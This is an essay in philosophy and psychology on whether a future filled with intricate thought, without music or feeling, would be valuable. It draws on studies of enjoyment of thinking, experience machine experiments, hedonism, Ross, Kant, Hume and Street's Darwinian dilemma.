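Anyone who thinks a galaxy of joyful mathematicians would be worth having probably enjoys mathematics or something like it. A critic can therefore accuse them of only expressing their own taste.

1. The people who praise a future of intricate thought are mostly people who enjoy intricate thought.
2. Their enjoyment explains their praise.
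3. So they would praise such a future whether or not it was good.
4. If people would hold an opinion whether or not it was true, their holding it is no evidence that it is true.
5. So their praise is no evidence that such a future would be good.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it undermines a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. A father who says that his daughter played best in a violin competition would probably have said so however she played, so the other parents ignore him. But she may still have played best. The argument can take away at most one piece of evidence that thought is valuable, and it cannot show that thought is worthless.

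### Who enjoys thinking?

Psychologists call a person's tendency to seek out and enjoy thinking their "need for cognition". In *The need for cognition*, Cacioppo and Petty (1982) compared the answers of university teachers and assembly line workers to build a questionnaire that measures it. One statement on the questionnaire is "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles I must solve". In one of their studies, people seemed on average to like a simple task and a complex one about equally, but those with a high need for cognition tended to prefer the complex task and those with a low need the simple one.

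*Cognitive Engagement and Subjective Well-Being in Adults* describes the liking for thought as a fairly stable trait with at most a moderate relation to ability, so it is not merely a side effect of being clever. This helps the critic, because it makes the love of thinking look like a matter of temperament, as the love of crowds is. Cacioppo and Petty assumed that academics enjoy thinking more than factory workers do, so their comparison cannot prove it, but it would be surprising if they were wrong. Many of the philosophers who ranked thought highest, including Aristotle, spent their lives thinking.

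Most people may not like hard thinking. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies in which 4,670 people did 358 different tasks. Fighter pilots flew simulators, trainee surgeons operated with robots, and people who rarely took trains found their way around a virtual station in Paris. Afterwards, participants rated how hard they had worked and how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they had felt. Groups that reported more effort also reported more of these feelings. David and colleagues tested whether 15 factors changed this pattern, including a university education and the freedom to decide how to do the task. The only significant difference was that effort felt somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia.

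Millions of people nevertheless play chess. David and colleagues suggest that players enjoy winning and feeling competent, and that these rewards outweigh the unpleasant effort. If mathematicians are similar, they love having understood something more than they love the work of understanding it. They would then have no reason to want a future with as much strenuous thinking as possible, and should prefer one where understanding comes easily.

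Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, think it is too early to conclude that thinking is unpleasant in itself. They accept that the association was strong (a coefficient of 0.85), but argue that the question about effort measured how difficult a task was, not how intensely people thought. It is also unclear whether any of the tasks involved thinking that people had chosen to do. Theories of intrinsic motivation predict that people who choose what to think about, such as a mathematician who takes a problem on holiday, feel better the harder they think. The meta-analysis also compared group averages, so it cannot show that any particular person dislikes effort.

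Researchers have studied freely chosen thought too, but mostly in the form of daydreaming. In 2014 Timothy Wilson and colleagues left people alone for up to 15 minutes with nothing to do but think. In one experiment, 42 people who had said they would pay to avoid an electric shock could give themselves one by pressing a button, and 18 did. Fox, Thompson and colleagues (2014) reexamined the data in *Is thinking really aversive?* and found that 14 of the 18 gave curiosity about the shock as a reason. On average, people had rated just thinking as "somewhat enjoyable". Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues (2014) replied in *Would you fund this movie?* that people had not enjoyed deliberate thought very much, even with time to prepare and choose their topics.

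Buttrick and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-cultural consistency and relativity in the enjoyment of thinking versus doing*, repeated a related experiment with 2,557 people in 11 countries. In every country, people enjoyed an ordinary solitary activity, such as reading or watching television, more than thinking for pleasure. People with a higher need for cognition enjoyed thinking more. Twelve minutes of daydreaming is very different from working on a conjecture, but the comparison is still relevant because novels and television dramas are forms of art, and most people seem to prefer them to their own thoughts.

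### Does enjoyment explain the praise?

The critic is probably right, then, that people who admire intricate thought mostly enjoy it and that this makes them unusual. It is harder to show that they praise it because they enjoy it. If enjoying thought were enough to make people praise it, nearly all philosophers should praise it. But Sidgwick and Moore both devoted their lives to intricate thinking, and Sidgwick found nothing ultimately desirable in knowledge apart from happiness, while Moore thought knowledge had little or no value by itself.

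People also praise thinking that they did not enjoy, as when a mathematician says that a proof was worth three miserable years. The critic can answer that misery biases people too. David and colleagues describe research on effort justification, the tendency of people who have suffered for a goal to infer that it must have been very valuable. That may well explain some mathematicians' opinions. But a critic who blames enjoyment when the work was pleasant and effort justification when it was not can dismiss anyone's praise without evidence about that particular person.

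People may instead enjoy thought because it is good. Someone with a trained ear enjoys a sonata partly because the pianist is playing it well, so their pleasure is a fairly good sign of good playing. If the joy of understanding is likewise a response to something good about understanding, as Aquinas's account of delight suggests, then enjoyment could explain the praise without discrediting it. But the critic can fairly reply that people also enjoy worthless things. Rawls's man who counts blades of grass may be as delighted with his totals as an astronomer is with a theory. An admirer of thought therefore needs some reason beyond the enjoyment itself to believe that it is a response to something good.

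### What kinds of life do people choose?

If people who do not much enjoy thinking also valued a life full of it, enjoyment could not explain why they valued it. No large survey seems to have measured public attitudes to a thought-only future. The nearest evidence comes from research on what the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues call a psychologically rich life. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful* describes such a life as full of interest, variety, novelty and changes of perspective. A happy life, by contrast, has comfort, joy and security, and a meaningful one has significance, purpose and coherence.

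Oishi and colleagues asked people in nine countries which of the three they would choose if they could have only one. Scientific American reported the results.

| Life chosen | Lowest share in any country | Highest share in any country |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 49.7% | 69.9% |
| Meaningful | 14.2% | 38.5% |
| Psychologically rich | 6.7% (Singapore) | 16.8% (Germany) |

In another study, they asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they regretted most and how undoing it would have changed their lives. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said their lives would have been psychologically richer.

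In all nine countries, a minority puts richness above happiness and meaning. That minority might be smaller if researchers did not suggest richness to people. Kashdan points out in *Psychological Richness* that when people described their ideal life in their own words, they wrote about things like family, work, money, stability and peace. Richness mostly appeared after researchers gave them a checklist that included it.

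A psychologically rich life is also very different from a life of thought alone. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) looked for the emotions most typical of each kind of life in two studies, of 158 and 435 people. Passion, delight and grief marked a rich life in the smaller study, and thrill, compassion and grief in the larger one. Unfeeling thinkers would have none of these emotions, but joyful thinkers could have all of them if they loved one another and sometimes lost someone.

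Oishi has also found that the best predictor of leading a rich life is openness to experience, a trait that psychologists usually take to include both an interest in ideas and a sensitivity to art. The people most attracted to intricate thought therefore often love art as well. This is a problem for the critic, because someone who merely projected their own tastes onto the far future would usually include music and novels as well as theorems.

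### The experience machine and the pull of the familiar

Even people with no special liking for thought might judge a thought-only future unfairly because it is so unlike the life they know. The best evidence about how people judge strange lives comes from Nozick's 1974 thought experiment. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would not know you were in the tank. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, and took this to show that they care about more than how their lives feel. The University of Notre Dame's *The Experience Machine* lists his reasons: people want to do things as well as seem to do them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

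Most people do refuse. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's question to first-year students in New Zealand, and 66 of 79 preferred reality. But in 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard had asked American students to imagine learning that they had spent their lives so far in such a machine and could now leave it. He told some of them that their real life was in a maximum security prison, and others that they were really millionaires in Monaco. Only 3 of 24 chose reality in the prison version, and even in the Monaco version half preferred to stay in the machine.

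De Brigard explained this as status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. His chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) adds risk aversion as another factor and discusses people who find fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. His original experiment does not remove the bias, because it made the machine the familiar option. The students would also have had to leave everyone they knew, and reluctance to do that is not necessarily irrational.

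Weijers tried to design a case in which neither option was more familiar. He described a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in the machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. When asked what would be best for Boris, 54.5% of the students chose the machine. But Weijers had made life in the machine far more enjoyable, so someone who valued reality could still choose the machine for the extra pleasure. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore told 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 chose reality.

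| Scenario | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| You are in reality and may enter the machine (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| You are in the machine, and reality is a prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| You are in the machine, and reality is wealth in Monaco (De Brigard) | 24 | 50% |
| A stranger has lived in both and enjoys the machine more (Weijers) | 77 | 54.5% |
| A stranger has lived in both and is equally happy in each (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |

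The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that choosing reality meant no loss for Boris, so anyone who even slightly suspected that reality matters had a reason to choose it. The result therefore suggests that most people give reality some weight, but doesn't show how much.

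Familiarity is only part of the explanation, but a large enough part to matter here. Everyone who reads about a thought-only future has lived with songs and meals, so refusing that future also means keeping what they know. We can reverse the question. Suppose you discover that you have always been one of the joyful thinkers, and that your memories of music and food come from a simulation you entered out of curiosity. You can go home to your colleagues and the problem you have worked on for a century, or stay in the simulation, with its music and physical pleasures, and never think as well again. If many people would go home, their horror at a future without music would be weaker evidence against that future. To avoid De Brigard's problem, researchers could ask the question about a stranger with no ties to either world.

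Löhr (2019) reports in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that some people who refuse the experience machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. The inhabitants of the far future are strangers to everyone alive now, so what a reader would want for their own life may be a poor guide to what would be good for those inhabitants.

Small changes to a story can also have large effects on people's answers. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill, the share of people who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. That may be partly because swallowing a pill is more familiar than floating in a tank. But the pill also leaves people in touch with the world and changes only how they feel.

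Philosophers are not much better at this than other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Löhr found them only slightly more consistent across versions of the story. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the others had failed to imagine the story as described, for instance by worrying about relatives they had been told to ignore. Much of the argument for and against unfeeling thought rests on philosophers' intuitions about Vulcans, zombies and the Blob, which are even further from ordinary life than a machine full of pleasant experiences.

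### Is the love of art any less personal?

Love of music is more widespread than love of number theory, so it looks less like a personal quirk. In *Universality and Diversity in Human Song* (2019), Samuel Mehr and colleagues found evidence of music in all 315 societies they checked. They also played people online recordings of 118 songs from 86 societies and asked them to guess whether each was a dance song, a lullaby, a love song or a healing song. Listeners were right about 42% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, although most of the songs came from societies they knew nothing about.

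This shows that the taste for music is not limited to one culture, but it may still be limited to humans. Researchers disagree about where the love of music came from. Charles Darwin thought that human ancestors sang to attract mates. In 1997 Steven Pinker suggested instead that music is "auditory cheesecake". People evolved to like fat and sugar, which cheesecake delivers in a large dose, and Pinker thought music similarly stimulates abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as language. In 2021 a group led by Patrick Savage argued that musicality evolved because it helps people bond. Another group, which included Mehr, argued that it evolved to send believable signals, for example when a group displays its unity to outsiders or a parent shows an infant that it has their attention.

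None of these theories gives a reason to expect music from minds that have no mates, infants, rival groups or ears. But they don't count against music's value either. Jealousy may be an adaptation, but few people admire it for that. If by-products were worthless, higher mathematics would be worthless too, because proving theorems about primes never helped human ancestors survive. Pinker's description of music fits number theory about as well.

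A reader of Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* proposed comparing the two more directly, by sorting human values according to which minds would probably have them. Part of the list follows.

| Minds likely to have the value | Examples |
|---|---|
| All intelligent beings | Power, resources |
| Creatures with roughly human intelligence | Knowledge, boredom |
| Products of evolutionary competition that cannot simply switch on their own pleasure | Pleasure, pain |
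| Creatures that reproduce sexually | Beauty, status, sex |
| Intelligent creatures that reproduce sexually | Music, art, literature, humour |
| Creatures from one particular environment | Salt, sugar |
| Creatures with one particular history | Mozart, a specific religion |

The reader expected any creature about as intelligent as a human to value knowledge, but expected only those that also reproduce sexually to value music and art. If that is right, the taste for thought is less parochial than the taste for art, and the objection that a value merely reflects its holders' tastes applies more strongly to art than to thought.

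The list is an educated guess about minds nobody has met, and its weakness here is that a mind may want knowledge only as a means to something else, as Alexander's paperclip maximizer does. People who admire a future of complex thought hope its inhabitants will love understanding for its own sake. A mind could also value knowledge without enjoying thinking, and would then be content to look up every answer in a table. The love of working things out could be as much an accident of human history as the love of singing.

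The list also links beauty to sexual reproduction, which may be too narrow, since the beauty mathematicians find in formulae has no obvious connection with sex. So the list makes it plausible that thought is the less parochial taste, though not by a very large margin.

A critic who would prefer a future full of happiness to one full of complex thought may also be expressing a local taste. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* reports large differences between societies in how happy people would ideally like to be. Many societies do not rank happiness among their highest values. Wanting as much of it as possible may be mainly a priority of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

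### Does explaining a liking discredit it?

The critic's argument would discredit praise of art and pleasure as much as praise of thought, because that praise also comes mostly from people who like what they are praising. Most people who say that a future without music would be poor enjoy music, and people who say that a good future must contain pleasure like pleasure. Moore, who ranked the enjoyment of beauty far above knowledge, played the piano and sang for his friends. His enjoyment might have led him to that ranking whether or not it was correct.

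A hedonist will object that pleasure is different, because anyone who feels it is directly aware of something good and does not have to infer its goodness from liking it. If the hedonist is right, valuing pleasure is more than a matter of taste. But the same then holds for the joy of finishing a proof, so the objection gives no reason to prefer a concert to a seminar.

The critic therefore has two consistent options. One is to ignore every judgment that could be explained by the tastes of the person making it. This excludes the claim that complex thought is valuable, but also the claim that thinkers without music are missing something. The other is to treat each person's enjoyment as weak evidence that what they enjoy is good. The mathematician's delight and the musician's would then both count, which favours a future with both but still gives joyful thought alone some value. A critic who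 trusts only the musician has to explain the difference. Saying that more people love music is not enough, because if they all love it for the same biological reason, their agreement may count for little more than one person's opinion.

Breaking the tie would require an independent reason to trust one liking over another. One suggestion is that the love of thought can be checked against something outside itself. A mathematician usually stops delighting in a proof when a colleague finds an error in it, but no discovery of that kind can show that a melody is mistaken. This difference suggests that delight in proofs depends on whether they are correct, but it won't persuade someone who doubts that correct proofs are worth having for their own sake.

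Judgements that go against the judge's own tastes would be better evidence. A person with musical anhedonia might still think that the world would be worse without music, and a person who finds mathematics tedious might still think it good for somebody to understand how galaxies form. Their own enjoyment could not explain these judgements, though respect for what other people enjoy might. Psychologists could use existing questionnaires on need for cognition and pleasure in music to find people who score low on each, then ask them to compare a world of joyful thinkers with no music and a world of equally joyful musicians with no mathematics.

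## Can a future be shown to be good without appeal to human tastes?

An argument that does not start from anyone's enjoyment might settle whether to trust the mathematician's delight or the musician's. Value realists think such arguments exist. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) explains that realists hold some things to be good or bad independently of everyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after careful reflection. Other philosophers doubt that value can exist apart from minds, but still look for judgements that every rational agent must accept or that all good judges would share.

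### What pleasure shows to anyone who feels it

Hedonists have the simplest argument, which is that anyone who feels pleasure knows from the feeling itself that it is good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended hedonism partly on these grounds in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). Neil Sinhababu develops the idea in more detail in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*.

Sinhababu begins by trying to undermine every other moral belief. At the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as part of a happy ending. If moral truth is objective, at least one side is wrong in every moral disagreement, so widespread disagreement means widespread error. Sinhababu concludes that most ways of forming moral beliefs are unreliable, and that people should keep only the beliefs they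 formed reliably.

The one reliable way he finds is to examine one's own experience. Just as someone looking at a lemon can notice that their experience of yellow is bright, he argues, someone feeling pleasure can notice that it is good. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something pleasant-tasting and is convinced again. Since the same experience would be just as good in anyone else, the argument extends to the pleasures of strangers and aliens.

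On this view, as on other forms of hedonism, joyful thinkers lose nothing by lacking music if they are just as happy without it. The complexity of their thinking adds no value either, so a galaxy of simple creatures in greater bliss would be better. Unfeeling thought fares worst. Sinhababu says that people should doubt moral facts unrelated to pleasure, not reject them, so his argument would leave us with no reason to believe that unfeeling thought has value, but wouldn't show that it has none.

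The step from how pleasure feels to what anyone should do about it is doubtful. A person can learn by introspection that pleasure feels a certain way and that they like it, but it seems to take a further judgement to conclude that the galaxy ought to contain as much of it as possible. Nobody who notices that yellow is bright concludes that the galaxy ought to be brighter. Introspection might also support the view that things other than pleasure are good. If understanding is an experience in its own right, as defenders of cognitive experience believe, a mathematician could look inward and find that both the understanding and the thrill that comes with it seem good.

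Sinhababu, in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*, offers another argument that would close the gap. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Something is good if and only if it should please every possible being that can have feelings about how the world is.
2. Something should please such a being if and only if it makes the being's pleasure accurate.
3. A feeling is accurate when it resembles what it represents, as sadness felt in sympathy with a friend resembles the friend's sadness. So the only thing that makes pleasure accurate for everyone is pleasure.
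4. So pleasure, and nothing else, is good.

He contrasts goodness with beauty, which need only please a particular person or culture. But his third premise is hard to accept, because a hope need not resemble its object. A doctor who hopes that a vaccine will work is not picturing something that feels like hope. The argument also relies only on the reactions of beings that can be pleased or displeased, so it excludes the judgments of unfeeling thinkers from a test whose result is unfavorable to them.

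### Ross's universes

The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that reflection reveals several goods besides pleasure. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he looked for them by comparing imaginary universes that differ in only one respect.

- Two universes contain equal pleasure, but everyone in one is virtuous and everyone in the other is vicious.
- Two universes contain equal virtue, but one is full of pleasure and the other is full of pain.
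- Two universes contain equal virtue and equal pleasure, but in one the virtuous people are happy and in the other the vicious people are.
- Two universes are equal in all these ways, but people in one understand the nature and laws of the universe far better.

Ross thought the first universe in each of the first three pairs was clearly better, and so was the universe with more understanding. He concluded that virtue, pleasure, happiness in proportion to virtue, and knowledge are all good in themselves. The only other goods he could find were combinations of these, such as the enjoyment of art, which he thought combined pleasure with insight into the thing enjoyed. He also thought that nobody who imagined a universe without minds would find anything good in it.

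Ross's last comparison is almost exactly what an admirer of complex thought needs, because he judged the civilisation that understands more to be better even when both are equally happy. He also ranked knowledge above pleasure, so he could see some value in thought without feeling. And because he did not count art as a separate good, joyful thinkers might lose rather little without it, since delight in a proof also combines pleasure with insight.

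Derek Parfit, another realist, gave critics more arguments. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he suggested that pleasure alone or knowledge alone may have little value, while enjoying worthwhile activities has a great deal. In the essay *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), he imagined a world that gradually loses its best music until people are left with only "muzak and potatoes". He suggested that losing one of the best things in life could make the world worse even if people gained more overall. On this view, if great music is one of those things, no number of theorems would make up for its absence.

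Ross asked whether anyone could doubt that, of two universes with equal pleasure, the one with more understanding is better. Sidgwick, however, doubted that knowledge was good apart from happiness. Such comparisons hold factors like pleasure equal, but they still depend on the judgement of whoever makes them. Ross was a scholar who spent years translating Aristotle, so his own tastes may have inclined him to value understanding.

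A realist can reply that some judgements about value are hard to dismiss as tastes. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight discomfort on a Wednesday. Most people think he is irrational, even though he is choosing what he wants. The example suggests that wanting something is not always enough to make it worth choosing. But the man's preference depends on an arbitrary distinction between days of the week, and a civilisation's preference for proofs over songs need not be arbitrary.

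Sidgwick, Ross and Parfit all allow that a future of joyful thought could be good. They disagree about the value of music and of thought without feeling, and an objective answer would be most useful on those two questions.

### What any agent must value

Kant looked for principles that would apply to every rational being. As Sinhababu recounts, he asked how a rule "valid only under the contingent conditions of humanity" could command the unlimited respect of every rational nature. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), the contemporary Kantian Christine Korsgaard tries to find what any agent must value, whatever its species.

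1. A reflective agent can step back from any desire and ask whether it is a reason to act.
2. She answers by relying on some idea of who she is, such as a mathematician, a parent or a friend.
3. She could give up any one of these roles, but she needs some role, because she is a being that cannot act without reasons.
4. So whenever she treats something as a reason, she is valuing herself as a being of this kind.
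5. Reasons are not private, so she must also value other beings of this kind.

David Enoch objected to arguments like this in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He imagined a "shmagent", who does most of what an agent does but does not accept the commitments that supposedly come with agency, and asked why anyone should be an agent instead. A Kantian can answer that asking for a reason is already part of being an agent, so nobody can ask the question from outside agency. Enoch thinks this misses the point, since someone who cannot leave a chess game may still have no reason to care about winning. The Kantian argument's last step is also doubtful, because a person might value her own capacity to choose without thinking that everybody else's matters as much.

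If the argument works, it applies to many thinkers who have never seen or heard anything, because none of its premises are about ears, bodies or music. People would then be wrong to kill a civilisation of joyful mathematicians or force them to learn music. The same protection might extend to philosophical Vulcans, if they can reflect on their reasons.

But respecting existing agents is different from having a reason to create more of them. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that anything important must be important to some creature. On her view, the mathematicians' discoveries could matter greatly to them, but there is no further standpoint from which a galaxy containing mathematicians is better than an empty one.

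### Would different minds agree?

Another hope is that very different minds would come to value the same things if they thought for long enough. Parfit made a similar claim in *On What Matters* (2011), that people would have similar beliefs about value if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He admitted that if they would still disagree deeply even then, it would be hard to maintain that anyone can recognise truths about value.

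Whether agreement would justify a value depends on what caused the agreement. Suppose that species on a thousand planets, with very different histories, all concluded that understanding is good for its own sake. If the best explanation was that they had noticed a truth, their agreement would be evidence for it. But if they agreed because curious animals find more food on every planet, they would be more like a thousand thermometers that give the same reading because they share a manufacturing fault. Their agreement would still be reassuring, because it would show that the love of understanding is not peculiar to one species and would give them a basis for living together.

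Human beings might not even agree with one another. Carlsmith calls the idea that most people would come to agree after reflection a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. His doubts about extreme optimisation apply here too, since a utilitarian with unlimited power who wants the most happiness would fill the universe with bliss, while one who cares only about preventing suffering might prefer an empty universe.

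Carlsmith also quotes Yudkowsky's reason for expecting minds to agree about facts but not about goals. A false belief about the world leads a mind to make predictions that fail, but an unusual goal need not cause such trouble, as long as the mind's goals are consistent with one another. So all capable minds might arrive at the same physics without agreeing that physics is worth doing for its own sake.

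Natural selection might still lead different species to share some values. In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky thought evolved aliens would very likely have something like pleasure and pain, because learning from reward and punishment is easy for evolution to find. He thought they were unlikely to have a sense of humour. If he is right, joy would be far less specific to humans than humour. Another reader of the essay proposed a list in which knowledge was similarly less specific to humans than music.

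Recent debate concerns whether competition would push artificial minds towards the same values too. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, including a worthless one. One critic replies that when minds compete and redesign themselves, those that value intelligence, a better understanding of the world and keeping their options open will outlast those with narrow goals. Even a power that ruled everything, the critic argues, would face errors, unfamiliar problems and conflict among its parts. The critic compares such a power to the British Empire, which was inventive at its height and later stagnated and dissolved.

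Defenders of the thesis answer that it is about which minds are possible, and that they never denied competition favours some goals over others. They add that minds could pursue intelligence in endlessly different ways, since there are endless kinds of mathematics alone.

Even if the critic is right about who would win, having reason to expect a future full of thought doesn't give us reason to welcome it. Winning depends on fitness, which even the mindless outsourcers in Bostrom's scenario have.

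### Better and worse taste

Even if music is good only because of how it affects people, some people may be better judges of it than others. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap.

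Hume thought critics could be similarly perceptive about art. He said a true judge needs good sense, a delicate perception of small differences, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. He took the standard of taste to be whatever such judges agree on. Some of these qualities can be checked separately, just as the key confirmed what the two men had tasted. This helps answer the worry that the standard is circular because it defines good art by good judges and good judges by their response to good art.

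Hume's standard of taste lets us criticise a mathematician who calls music empty after hearing only advertising jingles, or someone who admires a theory only because it is hard to read. But Hume thought that good judges agree because human beings are built alike, and even among them he allowed for harmless differences, such as a man preferring the love poet Ovid at twenty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Thinkers with an entirely different nature would not count as judges of a fugue at all, so we could not use his standard to call their judgment bad.

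In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant says that a person who enjoys wine from the Canary Islands should say only that it is agreeable to them, but someone who calls a thing beautiful expects everyone else to find it beautiful too. Kant thought people are entitled to expect this because the pleasure comes from the free play of imagination and understanding, which everyone needs in order to know anything. A sceptic can accept that everyone has both abilities and still doubt that the same objects will produce this free play in everyone.

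Kant limited the demand for agreement about beauty to human beings, who are both animal and rational. He wrote that agreeable things exist for animals as well as people, and the good for every rational being, but beauty only for human beings. A mind with no senses would therefore not be making a mistake if music meant nothing to it. Kant was reluctant to call geometrical figures beautiful merely because they are useful for solving problems, but he thought there was a better case for calling a proof beautiful, because it invigorates the imagination and the understanding. Joyful mathematicians with some imagination might therefore experience beauty even by his strict definition.

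Hume and Kant give us reasons to tell another human that a life without music would be missing something, but no reason to say the same to a species that could never have heard music.

### The Darwinian dilemma

Street argues that no realist can explain how people came to know the independent truths about value that realism requires.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. It gave human ancestors basic tendencies, such as a pull towards protecting their young, and people's considered judgements grew out of these. If humans had evolved more like social insects, they might care about their own survival only as far as it served the community.
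2. A realist must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about value, or that it had something to do with them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, trusting human values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by an extraordinary coincidence.
4. If it had something to do with them, selection must have favoured ancestors who could perceive what was really good. Street calls this the tracking account.
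5. The tracking account is a scientific hypothesis, and it has a better rival. On the adaptive link account, certain values spread because they led creatures to act in ways that helped them reproduce, whether or not the values were true.
6. So the realist has to accept either that most human judgements about value are probably wrong or a poor scientific explanation.

Street argues that when people think carefully about their values, they can only test some of them against others. If natural selection distorted all of them, careful thought can't be relied on to correct them, because the values used as tests are distorted too.

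Street's examples include survival, children, helping those who help you, and shunning those who harm you. The table extends her comparison to curiosity and the love of beauty.

| Attitude | Tracking account | Adaptive link account |
|---|---|---|
| Caring for one's children | Ancestors perceived that they ought to care for their children | Parents who cared for their children left more of them |
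| Curiosity | Ancestors perceived that understanding is good in itself | Animals that explored found food and shelter, and learned where the dangers were |
| Love of natural beauty | Ancestors perceived that some scenes are worth contemplating | A liking for green valleys and water drew them to places where they could live |

Curiosity helps animals discover truths, such as where water is, but they don't need to perceive that discovering truths is good in itself. The table's explanation of natural beauty is speculative, and the love of music or pure mathematics may be only a by-product of other abilities.

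Street's argument would still apply to these tastes if they were by-products. She grants that astrophysics is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. But an ability to perceive independent truths about value would have to be highly specialised, and she thinks it could no more arise by accident than the human eye could. She adds that any good causal explanation of human values raises the same problem if it never mentions truths about value. The dilemma therefore threatens the admirer of thought as much as the music lover.

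Realists have answered in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail, so selection may have favoured people who were sensitive to moral facts. Enoch instead tries to explain why our values match truths about value without supposing that we perceive those truths. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushes creatures to value what helps them survive, so it pushes them towards some true beliefs about value.

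Street would object that the assumption that survival is good is one of the judgements in question. Enoch can reply that nobody could defend the reliability of eyesight either without relying on something they had seen. That seems fair, but it leaves the realist with a modest result. That assumption may support the kind of curiosity that helps people find water. It offers much less support for spending a century on a conjecture with no practical use.

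Some people conclude on reflection that everyone's good matters equally, though evolution should have made them favour their relatives. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think reason must have led people to this principle, since natural selection does not seem to explain it. Even if they are right, the principle establishes only whose good counts, not whether that good consists of pleasure, knowledge or music.

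### Are pain and pleasure an exception?

Pain seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it, so it is one of the most tempting examples for a realist. Street responds with another dilemma, which depends on what "pain" means.

Suppose first that pain is a kind of sensation that a person might not mind. After certain drugs or operations, some patients say they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy the sensation. The patient still has good reasons to let the leg heal, such as being able to walk, but it is hard to believe that the enjoyable sensation is itself a reason to make it stop.

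Suppose instead that a sensation counts as pain only if the creature feeling it is drawn to avoid it. Then pain is always bad for that creature, but partly because of the creature's own attitude. Street concludes that the badness of pain depends on attitudes, and says a similar argument applies to the goodness of pleasure.

Many realists could accept nearly all of this. Parfit and Thomas Nagel, who are both realists, hold that pain is bad whatever anyone believes about it. They can still accept that a sensation hurts partly because the person having it dislikes it. On this definition of realism, which is looser than Street's, felt dislike can be part of what makes pain bad, but believing a mistaken theory that pain is good cannot make it any better.

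Sinhababu defends a stronger exception, arguing that evolution made introspection reliable because creatures needed to know what they were experiencing in order to form useful beliefs about their surroundings. The belief that pleasure is good would then be a by-product of a reliable ability. This is a better explanation than luck, but it works only if introspection can reveal that pleasure is good, as well as how it feels. That assumption was already the weak point of his argument for hedonism.

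If realists are right about pleasure, the joy of thinkers who enjoy their thinking is good independently of anyone's opinion. If Street is right, it is good for them because welcoming it is part of what makes it joy. On either view, its value does not depend on whether humans would enjoy the same things. This argument from pleasure does not apply to thinkers who feel nothing.

### Judging human values by human values

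In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that hardly any possible set of values would lead to a future worth having. The economist Robin Hanson asked in a comment whether the universe had therefore been terribly lucky to produce human values.

Yudkowsky replied that it only looks like luck because people are using human values to judge the path that led to human values. By that standard, evolution did well. But any reflective species would probably approve of its own values in the same way, and that approval would not be evidence that its values were better or worse than those of other species.

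Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice* (2006), argues that people should stop looking for a judge outside the human point of view. Human life can seem absurdly unimportant next to the size of the universe. Williams thinks people who feel this way confuse failing a cosmic test of importance with there being no such test. He mentions the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who said the size of the universe impressed him less than it did his friends.

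For the same reason, Williams holds that favouring human beings means thinking that they matter more "to us", not that they matter more to the universe. He imagines kind and reasonable aliens who have learned to run peaceful societies and offer to painlessly rid humanity of its prejudices and some of its cultural peculiarities. Someone who believes only in principles that all rational beings share might have to accept the offer. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

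Suppose the aliens were joyful mathematicians who thought music clouded the mind. Under Williams's argument, people would not have to prove that songs matter to the universe before refusing to give them up. But the argument would not show that the aliens' civilisation was bad. If the aliens stayed at home, people would not have to take sides. Williams also allows that other creatures could have a point of view that people could respect, and from the aliens' point of view their theorems might be very important.

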